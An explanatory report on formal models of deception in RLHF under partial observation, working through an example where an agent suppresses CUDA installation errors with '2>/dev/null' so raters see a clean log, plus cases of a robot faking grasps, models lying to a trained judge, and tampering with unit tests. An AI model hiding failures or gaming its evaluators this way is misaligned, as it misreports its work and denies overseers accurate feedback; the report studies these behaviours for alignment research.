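# Idealized evaluators in formal models of deception learned from human feedback: which predictions hold for real raters

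## The standard model: one evaluator who sees part of what the AI system did

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. People compare two samples of a system's behavior and pick the better one. A learning algorithm fits a numerical reward to those picks, and further training adjusts the system to score well on that reward. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have used some version of the method on their chat assistants.

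Raters can judge only what they see. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while the person grading it reads only a short log. Training then favors whatever makes the log look good. Usually that is good work, but a log can also look clean when the work went badly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from simulated robotics, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

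Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known mathematical treatment of the problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They proved that, under stated assumptions, training on feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of what the AI system did leads to specific kinds of misleading behavior. Formal work still starts from their model. For example, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate its main result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* before building their own method. The model's evaluator is an idealized person with fixed values and a fixed way of reading the log, whose choices follow a simple formula. Actual labels come from many raters, who are often in a hurry and work from written instructions. How much of the theory applies to them depends on which parts of the idealization each result needs, so the model has to be stated exactly.

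### Training on comparisons

The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who wanted to train agents on tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, that people can recognize when done well but cannot easily write down as a formula. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict these answers by assigning a reward to every moment of behavior, while the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward covered the rest.

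Language models are trained with the same procedure in three steps, which Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains for newcomers. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes methods that reward a model for answers a program can check. RLHF is mainly used where no such check exists, and there the quality of the training signal depends on the people who compare the answers.

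### Runs, returns and noisy choices

Lang and colleagues describe the AI system's task as a sequence of situations, called states, with one at the start and one after each action. One complete sequence is a run. Each state s has a reward R(s), which stands for everything the evaluator cares about in that state, and the return G of a run is the sum of its rewards. (The general definition can discount later rewards, but the examples do not.) A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Since the outcomes of actions can be uncertain, one policy can produce many runs, and its true value J is the average of G over them. An ordinary chatbot exchange is the special case where a run is one prompt and one answer.

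In their running example, an agent has to install the Nvidia drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on the card. Installing the drivers always works and adds 1 to the return. Installing CUDA succeeds with probability p, which adds another 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add `2>/dev/null` to the installation command to discard any error messages. If the installation then fails, nobody sees the failure, and the return drops by a further r because people dislike failures they cannot see. With r = 5, the return is 11 if both installations succeed, −4 if CUDA fails visibly, −9 if the failure is hidden, and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers.

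How does an evaluator choose between two runs, A and B? The standard answer is the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

The evaluator is more likely to choose the run with the higher return, and the probability rises with the gap between the two returns. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the evaluator chooses the better run. With β = 1, the evaluator chooses it 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5. With β = 0.1, a gap of 5 gives only 62%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard practice uses one fixed β to represent how noisy all the feedback is.

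The learner uses the same formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, to turn many comparisons into one score per item. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

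When the formula is a correct description of the evaluator, the learner can run it backwards. From the fraction P of times that A wins against B, the gap in returns is

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)).

When the evaluator sees everything, enough comparisons therefore reveal every return up to a shared constant, and the constant does not affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this result about RLHF from earlier work by Joar Skalse and others.

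In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had already added to the formula a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the gap between the options is. This caps the predicted chance that a rater picks the better option at 95%. Lang and colleagues use the formula without this change.

### What the evaluator sees and believes

The evaluator in the new model sees the output of an observation function instead of the state itself. Here, that output is the lines that a command writes to a log. Several states may produce the same observation. For example, the log contains only a success message for the drivers whether the agent installs the drivers and stops, or installs them and then fails to install CUDA with error messages switched off. The task allows eight different runs but only five different logs.

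When a log is ambiguous, the evaluator forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each run that could have produced the log. For the log with only the driver message, the belief can be described by one number, the suspicion p_H, which is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The remaining 1 − p_H goes to the innocent explanation that the agent never tried to install CUDA. The general theory accepts any probabilities that add up to one, so the belief doesn't have to be accurate or based on sound reasoning.

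The observed return, G_obs, is the average return over that belief. For the ambiguous log it comes to

G_obs = (1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r),

or 1 − 10p_H when r = 5. The evaluator then chooses between logs by the Boltzmann formula, with observed returns in place of true ones.

The learning algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw the whole run, so when it inverts the formula it recovers G_obs instead of G. Consider a comparison between a hidden failure and a visible one, with p_H = 0.3 and β = 1 (calculated for this report). An evaluator who saw everything would weigh −9 against −4 and prefer the hidden failure in 0.7% of cases. An evaluator who sees only the logs weighs −2 against −4 and prefers the hidden failure in 88% of cases. From the choices based on logs alone, the algorithm infers that hiding a failure is better than showing it by 2, when it is worse by 5. Collecting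 more comparisons makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it.

A policy's apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the runs the policy produces. With deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, RLHF treats the policy with the highest J_obs as best. As Lang explains in the post introducing *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a policy with a high J makes good runs probable, whereas one with a high J_obs makes them seem probable to the evaluator.

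J_obs and J differ partly because the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that the two would be equal for every policy if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent followed and updated on the log by the rules of probability. In the example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always attempts the installation with messages switched off would take a missing CUDA line as certain failure, so p_H would be 1 and hiding would gain nothing. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic and use it only to show where the gap comes from.

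### Inflation and overjustification

The observed return G_obs can be higher or lower than the true return G. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error as the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no excess. At p_H = 0.3 and r = 5, the run with a hidden failure has an observed return of −2 and a true return of −9, so its overestimation error is 7. The run that stops after the drivers also has an observed return of −2, but its true return is 1, so its underestimation error is 3. The agent in that second run did nothing wrong, but the evaluator undervalues the run because other agents might have produced the same log while hiding something.

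When every answer is either right or wrong and the evaluator is always sure of their judgment, the average overestimation error is the probability that an answer is wrong and the evaluator accepts it.

Two failure modes follow, and both compare a policy with a reference policy, which in the main theorem is the truly best one.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its apparent value J_obs is higher too.
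- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its true value J is lower too.

"Deceptive" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday use. Under this definition, a policy is deceptive if the evaluator forms false beliefs and the policy benefits from them. The system need not want anyone to believe something false, and Lang's post says explicitly that it may not. This makes the definition easy to apply to a trained system, but a charge of deception in the ordinary sense would need more evidence.

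Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, since informing the evaluator is usually good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes and leave the rest for planning. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the advisor is better informed, but the project suffers because no time is left for planning.

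### The installation example in numbers

Set p = 0.5 and r = 5, and assume that the agent installs the drivers. It can then stop there, install CUDA with normal logging, or install CUDA with error messages switched off. Normal logging leaves no ambiguity, so its true and apparent values are both 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. Hiding the errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1 and an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (1 − 10p_H) = 6 − 5p_H. The table shows the results for a trusting and a suspicious evaluator, calculated here from the paper's formulas.

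| Policy after installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs at p_H = 0.3 | Apparent value J_obs at p_H = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

With the trusting evaluator, hiding looks better than honest installation by 1 but is actually worse by 2.5. Training therefore selects hiding. This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 3.5 and the apparent value rises from 3.5 to 4.5. With the suspicious evaluator, honest installation correctly looks best.

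The switch comes at a point that one can calculate. Hiding and honest logging differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure then has a value of −4, and a hidden one looks like 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding looks better as long as

p_H < 5 / (5 + r),

which is 0.5 when r = 5. The chance of success p has dropped out. It affects how much the agent gains by hiding, but the point at which hiding starts to pay stays where it is. The penalty r does move that point. If people mind a hidden failure three times as much (r = 15), a suspicion of 0.25 is enough to deter hiding, and at r = 45 a suspicion of 0.1 will do. At r = 0 hiding pays at any suspicion short of certainty, but then nothing is lost by it either, because people do not care whether they see the failure.

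Suspicion also does harm when CUDA is unlikely to install. Below p = 1/3, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but training on this feedback can never produce that policy as long as success is possible. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. An attempt with messages switched off produces the same log when it fails and a visible success when it succeeds, so it always looks better than stopping. Which policy the agent learns instead depends on p_H. In an example worked here, with p = 0.2, r = 5 and p_H = 0.7, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −6, hiding looks like −2.6, and an attempt with normal logging is worth −1 and looks like −1. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, because the log proves that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 7 to 0 while the true value falls by 2.

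Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in simulation. They fixed p at 0.5, varied both r and the suspicion, trained a reward model on the choices of a synthetic evaluator, and computed the best policy for the resulting reward. The policy switched from hiding to honest logging exactly where the formula predicts. In a companion example, the agent installs Python and can then install the package NumPy, whose successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can accept a small penalty to produce a long log that proves success, or skip the package and let a trusting evaluator assume it is installed. The simulations again agreed with the theory, except in four settings where the agent chose the long log and the theory predicted it would skip the package.

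These simulations are a good check on the algebra but provide little evidence about people. The synthetic evaluator was built to follow the Boltzmann formula. The reward model was trained on exact choice probabilities for all 28 possible pairs of the eight runs, so its training data had no noisy labels or missing comparisons.

### What the model assumes

The exactness of the threshold comes from a set of assumptions, some of them easy to miss because the example satisfies them so naturally.

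- The evaluator chooses by the Boltzmann formula, applied to the expected return under the belief, with the same β for every comparison. Behind this stands a further assumption of competence: shown a complete run, the evaluator would value it correctly.
- Observations are deterministic and fixed. A given state always yields the same observation, and the evaluator cannot open another file or ask a question. The agent can influence the log only through the states that it brings about. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out an agent that reports on its own work, such as an asset manager that assures its client of gains that do not exist.
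- There is one evaluator, with one set of values, one belief for each possible log, and no memory. An answer does not depend on the comparisons that came before it, and the belief does not shift as the agent's policy changes.
- Comparisons are unlimited and cover all pairs of runs, so that the learner knows every choice probability exactly. The learner can also represent whatever return function those probabilities imply.
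- Optimization is exact: the trained system follows a policy that really does maximize J_obs. In practice developers hold training back on purpose. Lambert describes the usual device, a penalty on moving too far from the model that training started with.
- The learner is unaware that the view is partial, and interprets each choice as if the evaluator had seen the whole run.

The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that this evaluator differs from a real person. It assumes Boltzmann choice on an expected value, "which is unrealistic for actual humans", and people in a complex environment form beliefs about a few features of what happened, not about complete sequences of states. The paper defends the assumption of a single evaluator by pointing to cases where a constitution or a written specification of the desired behavior guides the choices. Lang's post calls that assumption somewhat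 reasonable because developers probably train their raters to judge alike.

They defend the choice formula differently, calling it an optimistic assumption and expecting practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive. They may well be right about how much harm a partial view does overall, but they don't prove it. Their expectation also leaves open whether the harm would take the same form, or hiding would begin at the same point, for people who choose in some other way.

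Li and colleagues object on more practical grounds that methods of this kind need someone to write down the evaluator's possible beliefs in advance, which does not transfer to open-ended work by language agents. In the installation task, the relevant belief is a single number, p_H. For an agent that has spent a day editing a large codebase, nobody can list the runs that could have produced its final report or assign each a probability. The objection applies more to attempts to correct for the evaluator's belief than to the warning itself, since an agent can benefit from a false belief that nobody has written down.

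### Five predictions

The theory makes five claims that can be checked against real raters. The first three concern ordinary RLHF, where the learner does not account for the evaluator's partial view. The last two concern a hypothetical learner with a correct or nearly correct description of the evaluator.

1. Training selects what looks good. Among the available policies, RLHF favors the one with the highest apparent value J_obs, whatever its true value.
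2. Any resulting loss shows up as deceptive inflation or overjustification. If the selected policy is truly worse than the best one, then compared with the best one it must show at least one of the two, which follows from simple bookkeeping with the two errors.
3. Hiding starts at a computable level of suspicion. In the installation task an agent that tries to install CUDA will hide its failures if p_H is below 5/(5 + r) and show them if p_H is above it.
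4. Feedback plus a known evaluator fixes values up to the ambiguity. A learner that knows precisely what the evaluator sees and believes can work out the true returns, apart from a shared constant and the ambiguity, meaning those differences between possible human values that no amount of feedback can reveal.
5. Small errors about the evaluator cause small errors about values. If there is no ambiguity, and the learner's description of the evaluator's beliefs is off by a sufficiently small amount, then the returns that it infers are off by an amount that shrinks in proportion.

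## Why a loss must show up as inflation or overjustification, and what the proof needs

When RLHF selects a policy that is truly worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues' proof is mostly subtraction and uses far fewer of the model's assumptions than one might expect.

In any single run, at most one of the two errors is above zero. With E⁺ for the overestimation error and E⁻ for the underestimation error, it follows that

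E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G.

The same equation holds on average over the runs that a policy produces. Writing E⁺(policy) and E⁻(policy) for the average errors,

E⁺(policy) − E⁻(policy) = J_obs(policy) − J(policy).

Now write this once for the selected policy and once for the truly best one, subtract, and rearrange:

[E⁺(selected) − E⁺(best)] + [E⁻(best) − E⁻(selected)] = [J_obs(selected) − J_obs(best)] + [J(best) − J(selected)].

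The first bracket on the right is the gain in apparent value, which can't be negative because RLHF selected the policy with the highest J_obs. The second is the loss of true value, which is positive by assumption. The left side is therefore positive, so at least one of its brackets must be positive. If underestimation fell, the policy shows overjustification, since its true value is also lower. If overestimation rose, the policy shows deceptive inflation, provided its apparent value is higher.

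The installation tasks give an example of each outcome. Hiding errors at p_H = 0.3 has an apparent value of 4.5 and a true value of 1, and the difference of 3.5 equals the average overestimation error. In the companion task, shown in the table's third row, a successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message. The installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message is 90% sure that it worked. Lang and colleagues' simulated agent learned to skip the installation, which counts as both inflation and overjustification. The differences are calculated here from the paper's formulas. In each row, the sum of the two changes in error equals the sum of the two changes in value.

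| Selected policy, compared with the best one | Rise in overestimation | Fall in underestimation | Gain in apparent value | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide CUDA errors instead of logging them (p = 0.5, p_H = 0.3) | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA with full logging instead of stopping (p = 0.2, p_H = 0.7) | 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Skip NumPy instead of installing it with normal logging | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2 |

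The argument does not cover ties in apparent value. Deceptive inflation requires the selected policy to have a strictly higher apparent value than the truly best policy, but the two might be equal. At p = 0.5, r = 5 and p_H exactly 0.5, hiding and honest logging both have an apparent value of 3.5. If training selects hiding, the true value is 2.5 lower and overestimation 2.5 higher than with honest logging, yet neither definition applies (worked here). The theorem in the main text rules this case out by requiring that the truly best policy does not also maximize J_obs. The appendix version omits that condition, and a line near the end of its proof reverses the inequality between the two true values, but neither error affects the main theorem.

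### What the proof uses

The algebra requires that the selected policy score higher than the reference policy but have a lower true value. Neither policy has to be optimal by either measure.

The rest of the model supports an earlier step, in which Lang and colleagues show that the learner's score is G_obs. That step needs the Boltzmann formula, because the learner recovers differences in value by inverting it. It also needs one evaluator with one belief for each log, or there would be no single G_obs to recover. Finally, it needs observations to be deterministic. If the same run can produce several logs, the frequency of each choice is an average over several logistic curves, and inverting that average does not give the average difference in value.

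The learner must also be able to score a run as a whole, since G_obs is not always a sum of rewards for separate states. Lang and colleagues' simulations used one reward per state, and could match the theory exactly only because of the simplifying assumption that the evaluator is as suspicious of an empty log as of a log with only the driver message. If the two levels of suspicion differ, no set of rewards for states reproduces G_obs (worked here). Rewards that add up over states give the drivers the same value whether or not a visible CUDA failure follows, but when the levels of suspicion differ, the drivers' apparent value depends on whether one follows.

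If one of these conditions fails, training optimizes some other score, which might come from a crowd of raters who disagree, a reward model trained on too little data, or an automated test suite. We can then define the two errors as the amounts by which this score lies above or below the true return. The first equation still holds, because it holds for any two numbers, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Lang and colleagues extend their result in a similar way to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

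So the second prediction holds however we relax the assumptions about the evaluator, because it has so little content. If a worse policy wins on score, the score must overstate its value relative to the better one's. The argument doesn't show how often this happens or which policy wins.

The theorem does limit the loss. Li and colleagues restate it in terms of a policy's evaluation error, J_obs − J. A truly inferior policy can score highest only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the true loss. So if no run's score is more than 7 too high or 3 too low, the loss from optimizing the score can't exceed 10. Errors of 7 and 3 are the largest in the installation task at p_H = 0.3 and r = 5 (calculated for this report), where the actual loss at p = 0.5 is 2.5. The limit is loose, but it holds for any source of scores.

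### The label depends on where the scale starts

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices and the best policy unchanged, but it changes the two errors because they measure the distance between the score and the true return. The table shows the effect on one case of each failure, calculated here with r = 5.

| Constant added to every score | Hiding errors, compared with honest logging (p = 0.5, p_H = 0.3) | Attempting CUDA with full logging, compared with stopping (p = 0.2, p_H = 0.7) |
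|---|---|---|
| −7 | Underestimation falls from 7 to 3.5: overjustification | Underestimation falls from 14 to 7: overjustification |
| 0 | Overestimation rises from 0 to 3.5: deceptive inflation | Underestimation falls from 7 to 0: overjustification |
| +7 | Overestimation rises from 7 to 10.5: deceptive inflation | Overestimation rises from 0 to 7: deceptive inflation |

In general, adding a large enough constant puts every score above the true return. This leaves no underestimation to reduce, so any loss must appear as deceptive inflation. Subtracting a large enough constant makes every loss appear as overjustification. For constants between these extremes, a policy can receive both labels. With a constant of −3.5, for example, hiding errors raises overestimation from 0 to 1.75 and lowers underestimation from 3.5 to 1.75.

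In the bottom right cell, the agent has logged everything it did and the log misleads nobody, but the agent's numbers still meet the definition of deceptive inflation.

Lang and colleagues avoid this problem in theory because they define the errors with G_obs, which has the right zero because it is an average of true returns. One can compute G_obs after writing down the evaluator's beliefs and values, as one does in a simulation. With only a trained reward model, one has to choose the zero first. In the installation task, one could take a run that raters see in full, such as a visible failure, and shift all the scores until that run has its true value of −4. This restores the original labels. For an essay or a large codebase, though, it's hard to say what the true value of even one run would be on the scale of the learned scores.

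The scale has to match as well. A learner that assumes the wrong β rescales all the scores, which changes the errors but not the best policy. Li and colleagues' version of the theorem is safer to apply to a trained system in one respect, because subtracting one evaluation error from another cancels any added constant. But it no longer distinguishes inflation from overjustification.

### What the word "deceptive" needs

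If shifting the scale can make an open log count as "deceptive" inflation, the score alone is not enough reason to call it deceptive. Lang and colleagues take their notion of deception from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They use overestimation to represent the false belief and a higher J_obs to represent the other outcome.

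The first of these substitutions is imperfect. Suppose that 30% of all logs with only the driver message come from hidden failures. An evaluator with p_H = 0.3 is then perfectly calibrated, and its errors of 7 on each hidden failure and 3 on each honest stop cancel on average (0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3). The belief becomes false when the agent starts to hide errors on every attempt, so that every such log comes from a hidden failure, while the evaluator stays at 0.3. The false belief is systematic because the policy changes while the belief stays fixed, and one can't see that in a single overestimated run.

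The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* says that deception, as traditionally defined, requires intent. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Without the intent requirement, the definition would be too broad. It would count a white object in red light as deceiving, and also a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers use "mislead" for the wider category that includes causing false beliefs by accident.

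Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, in *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, quote a formal definition of deception for AI systems that Francis Rhys Ward and others proposed in 2023. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the first agent does not believe. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain how to test for this from behavior alone. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. It intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it willing to switch to another policy.

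Their example is a war game in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. A weak defender would rather retreat, but it cares more about not being attacked, so it stands its ground and the attacker leaves it alone. The weak defender would retreat if the attacker were certain never to attack, which shows that it stands its ground to influence the attacker. The bluff therefore counts as deception.

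The same tests work on the hidden CUDA failure. In this report's own worked example, which ignores noise in the evaluator's choices, the false statement is that the agent never tried to install CUDA, and the evaluator compares the ambiguous log with a visible failure.

- At p_H = 0.3 and r = 5, the evaluator prefers the ambiguous log, −2 against −4. An evaluator who knew that the agent had never tried would choose the same way, and one who knew about the hidden failure would not. So the evaluator believes the false statement in the required sense.
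- If the log had no influence on the score, the agent would have no reason to prefer hiding to honest logging. So it hides in order to influence the evaluator.
- The agent sees the full state, and nothing it does treats the installation as never attempted. So it does not believe the statement.

The first condition holds exactly when p_H is below 5/(5 + r), which is also the threshold at which hiding becomes advantageous. At r = 45, an evaluator with p_H = 0.2 is 80% confident in the innocent explanation but does not count as believing it by this test, because the remaining doubt is enough to change the choice.

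The third condition is weaker than in the traditional definition. This suits the agent because it turns off the error messages before it knows whether the installation will fail, so it can't yet believe that a failure occurred. In a similar human case from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and turns out to be wrong. He has deceived her under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, since it is enough that he did not believe what he told her.

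Both definitions therefore classify the agent in the example as deceptive. They differ on false beliefs that arise as a side effect. Park and colleagues count imitation as a kind of deception, as when a language model repeats the common belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because its training text did. Under the intention-based definition, this is an error, not deception, unless the model repeats the claim because of its effect on the listener. The definitions differ in the same way on an agent that adds `2>/dev/null` only because many scripts in its training data do so.

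Park and colleagues defend the broader definition on practical grounds. Whether AI systems have beliefs and goals is controversial, and the harm from systematic false beliefs doesn't depend on the answer. They think there are good arguments for attributing beliefs and goals to some current systems, but don't want research and regulation to wait for philosophers to agree.

Intent also matters in practice because it affects what happens after a fix. If developers block `2>/dev/null`, an agent that used it out of habit will log its errors, but one that used it because hidden failures scored better has a reason to find another way to hide them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intent by this kind of reason, so an agent intends the specific outcomes that give it reason to choose its policy.

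The test is hard to apply. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception in every possible situation of a game, and used it to train agents that did not deceive in two tiny games. They warn that this exhaustive check may become intractable in larger ones. Hofstätter and colleagues worked with language models. They trained a judge model to be wrong on questions about fruit, then trained other models to satisfy it. Some of these learned to contradict the text in front of them. One said that apples have a lot of potassium when the text said they have little, and denied it when the text said they have a lot. Since its answer changed with the text, the model had evidently used the information it contradicted, which is good evidence of lying. Hofstätter and colleagues also claim that the models intended to deceive, because training rewarded them for being judged truthful, but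 they call this argument informal.

The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require intent for deception, but it does require three observable signs that a false signal is more than an accident: the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the signaler, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver does. These are reasonable things to measure in a trained agent. But the survey also allows the receiver to be an automated evaluation system, and counts tampering with unit tests as deception even though a test suite has no beliefs. Its formal definition also refers to what the signaler believes, so it still raises some questions about the minds of AI systems.

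The broad sense is enough for deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it, as long as an actual person holds the false belief. A claim that a particular agent hides failures on purpose needs an experiment that changes the agent's reward. One would retrain the agent with scores that no longer depend on whether the error messages appear, and see whether it still suppresses them.

### Misleading behavior without a loss

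None of these definitions of deception requires that anyone end up worse off. Lang and colleagues give a family of small examples in which misleading the evaluator and choosing badly can each happen without the other. An agent picks one of four actions, a, b, c or d. The evaluator can't tell a from b, or c from d, and considers the members of each pair equally likely, so each pair looks worth the average of its two values. In each example, one action sometimes produces another's result instead of its own. The paper gives only the order of the values, so the numbers here are made up to fit that order.

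| Values of a, b, c, d | Slip | Action that training selects | Looks worth | Truly worth | Truly best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −100, 6, 4 | d leads to b 1% of the time | c | 5 | 6 | a |
| 10, −100, 6, 12 | d leads to b 1% of the time | c | 9 | 6 | d |
| 10, 6, 4, 0 | a leads to d 50% of the time | b | 8 | 6 | b |
| 10, 6, 4, 0 | b leads to d 10% of the time | a | 8 | 10 | a |

In the first row, training selects c, which is better than it looks but worse than a. The evaluator values a at −45 because it looks just like the disastrous b. The second row changes only the value of d. Training still selects c for the same reason, but c now looks better than it is. Lang and colleagues point out that training therefore does not select for misleadingness as such.

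The third row matters most for anyone who audits a deployed system. The evaluator consistently overestimates action b by 2 because b looks like a, which is more valuable when it works. But a goes wrong half the time, so b is the best choice available. An auditor who measured only overestimation would flag this agent and pass the agent in the first row, which wastes 4.

Action b meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to c, because its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher. But b's true value is also higher, by 2. The definition has no condition on true value, so the label indicates harm only when the reference policy has the higher true value.

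## What changes when choices are not Boltzmann-rational

A loss from training on scores has to show up as inflation or overjustification whatever rule the evaluator follows. The threshold for hiding, p_H < 5/(5 + r), is more delicate, because Lang and colleagues derive it from one particular rule. Applied to logs, the Boltzmann formula combines four claims about the evaluator:

- The evaluator values an ambiguous log by averaging over what might have happened, weighting each possibility by its probability.
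- Nothing affects the choice between two logs except the difference between their values.
- The chance of choosing the better-looking log rises with that difference along a logistic curve.
- The inverse temperature β is the same for every comparison.

A person can violate any one of these assumptions and still satisfy the others. In the installation task, the averaging matters a great deal, but the logistic curve hardly matters.

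### Other ways to value a silent log

Suppose r = 1, so that people mind a hidden failure only slightly more than a visible one, and the evaluator is fairly suspicious, with p_H = 0.7. If the log contains only the driver message (the "silent log"), the agent either stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who averages over these two possibilities values the silent log at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−5) = −3.2. A visible failure is worth −4, so the agent gets a higher value by hiding the failure.

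An evaluator might instead settle on the most likely explanation and ignore the other. At p_H = 0.7 that explanation is a hidden failure, so the silent log is worth −5 and honest logging scores higher. This evaluator has the same values and belief as the one who averages, but the trained agent behaves differently. The threshold moves from 5/6 to 1/2 and stays there for every positive r, because the size of the penalty doesn't affect which explanation is more likely.

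Two simpler rules don't use p_H. An evaluator who ignores what is missing from a log sees that the drivers were installed and values the log at 1, so hiding always benefits the agent. If the evaluator instead assumes the worst, they value the log at −4 − r, and hiding never benefits the agent as long as r is above zero.

People may also react less than proportionally to large gains and losses. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models this by replacing a gain of size x with log(1 + x) and a loss of size x with −c log(1 + x), where c is a constant for loss aversion. The paper applies the formula to single rewards, while the table applies it to whole returns, with c = 1, and then averages the results. All the figures were calculated for this report.

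| How the evaluator values the silent log | Value at p_H = 0.7, r = 1 | Hiding pays below (r = 1) | Hiding pays below (r = 5) | Hiding pays below (r = 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over the explanations | −3.2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Averages after shrinking large gains and losses | −1.8 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Acts on the likeliest explanation | −5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ignores what is missing | 1 | always pays | always pays | always pays |
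| Assumes the worst | −5 | never pays | never pays | never pays |

The differences are largest when a hidden failure is very bad. At r = 45, a suspicion of 0.1 is enough to deter hiding if the evaluator averages. Deterrence takes a suspicion of 0.5 if the evaluator shrinks large losses or acts on the most likely explanation, because both kinds of evaluator give too little weight to an unlikely but severe failure.

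Each of the five rules gives the silent log a single value, and hiding beats honest logging exactly when that value is above −4. The first prediction, that training selects the policy that looks best, therefore holds as long as "best" is judged by the evaluator's own rule. The third prediction holds only in part. There may still be a level of suspicion at which the agent switches to honest logging, but two of the five rules have no such level, and for the others it can't be computed from p_H and r without knowing how the evaluator reasons.

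When an installation will probably fail (p below 1/3), the agent should stop after the drivers, but none of the five evaluators can teach it to. As with averaging, an attempt with error messages switched off always looks better than stopping, because all five prefer a visible success to a silent log. At p = 0.2 and r = 1, stopping is worth 1. An evaluator who ignores what is missing instead gets an agent that hides its failures, worth −1.8, and one who assumes the worst gets an agent that makes the same attempt with full logging, worth −1.

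Averaging also assumes that a rater's probabilities are consistent with one another, and people's often aren't. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* opens with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, although she can't be both without being a bank teller. A rater reading a log could make the same mistake, judging a detailed story in which the installation succeeded quietly to be more probable than the installation succeeding at all. No probability distribution over complete runs represents such a rater's beliefs, so the theory's p_H is undefined for that rater.

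### When the shape of the noise matters

If the evaluator averages correctly but the errors don't follow a logistic curve, the same policy still wins in the installation task (worked out here), because the result depends only on the order of the three logs' scores, not on the distances between them. Hiding and honest logging differ only after a failed installation, so the choice between them depends on whether the silent log scores above the visible failure. Hiding and stopping differ only when the installation would have succeeded, so that choice depends on whether a visible success scores above the silent log.

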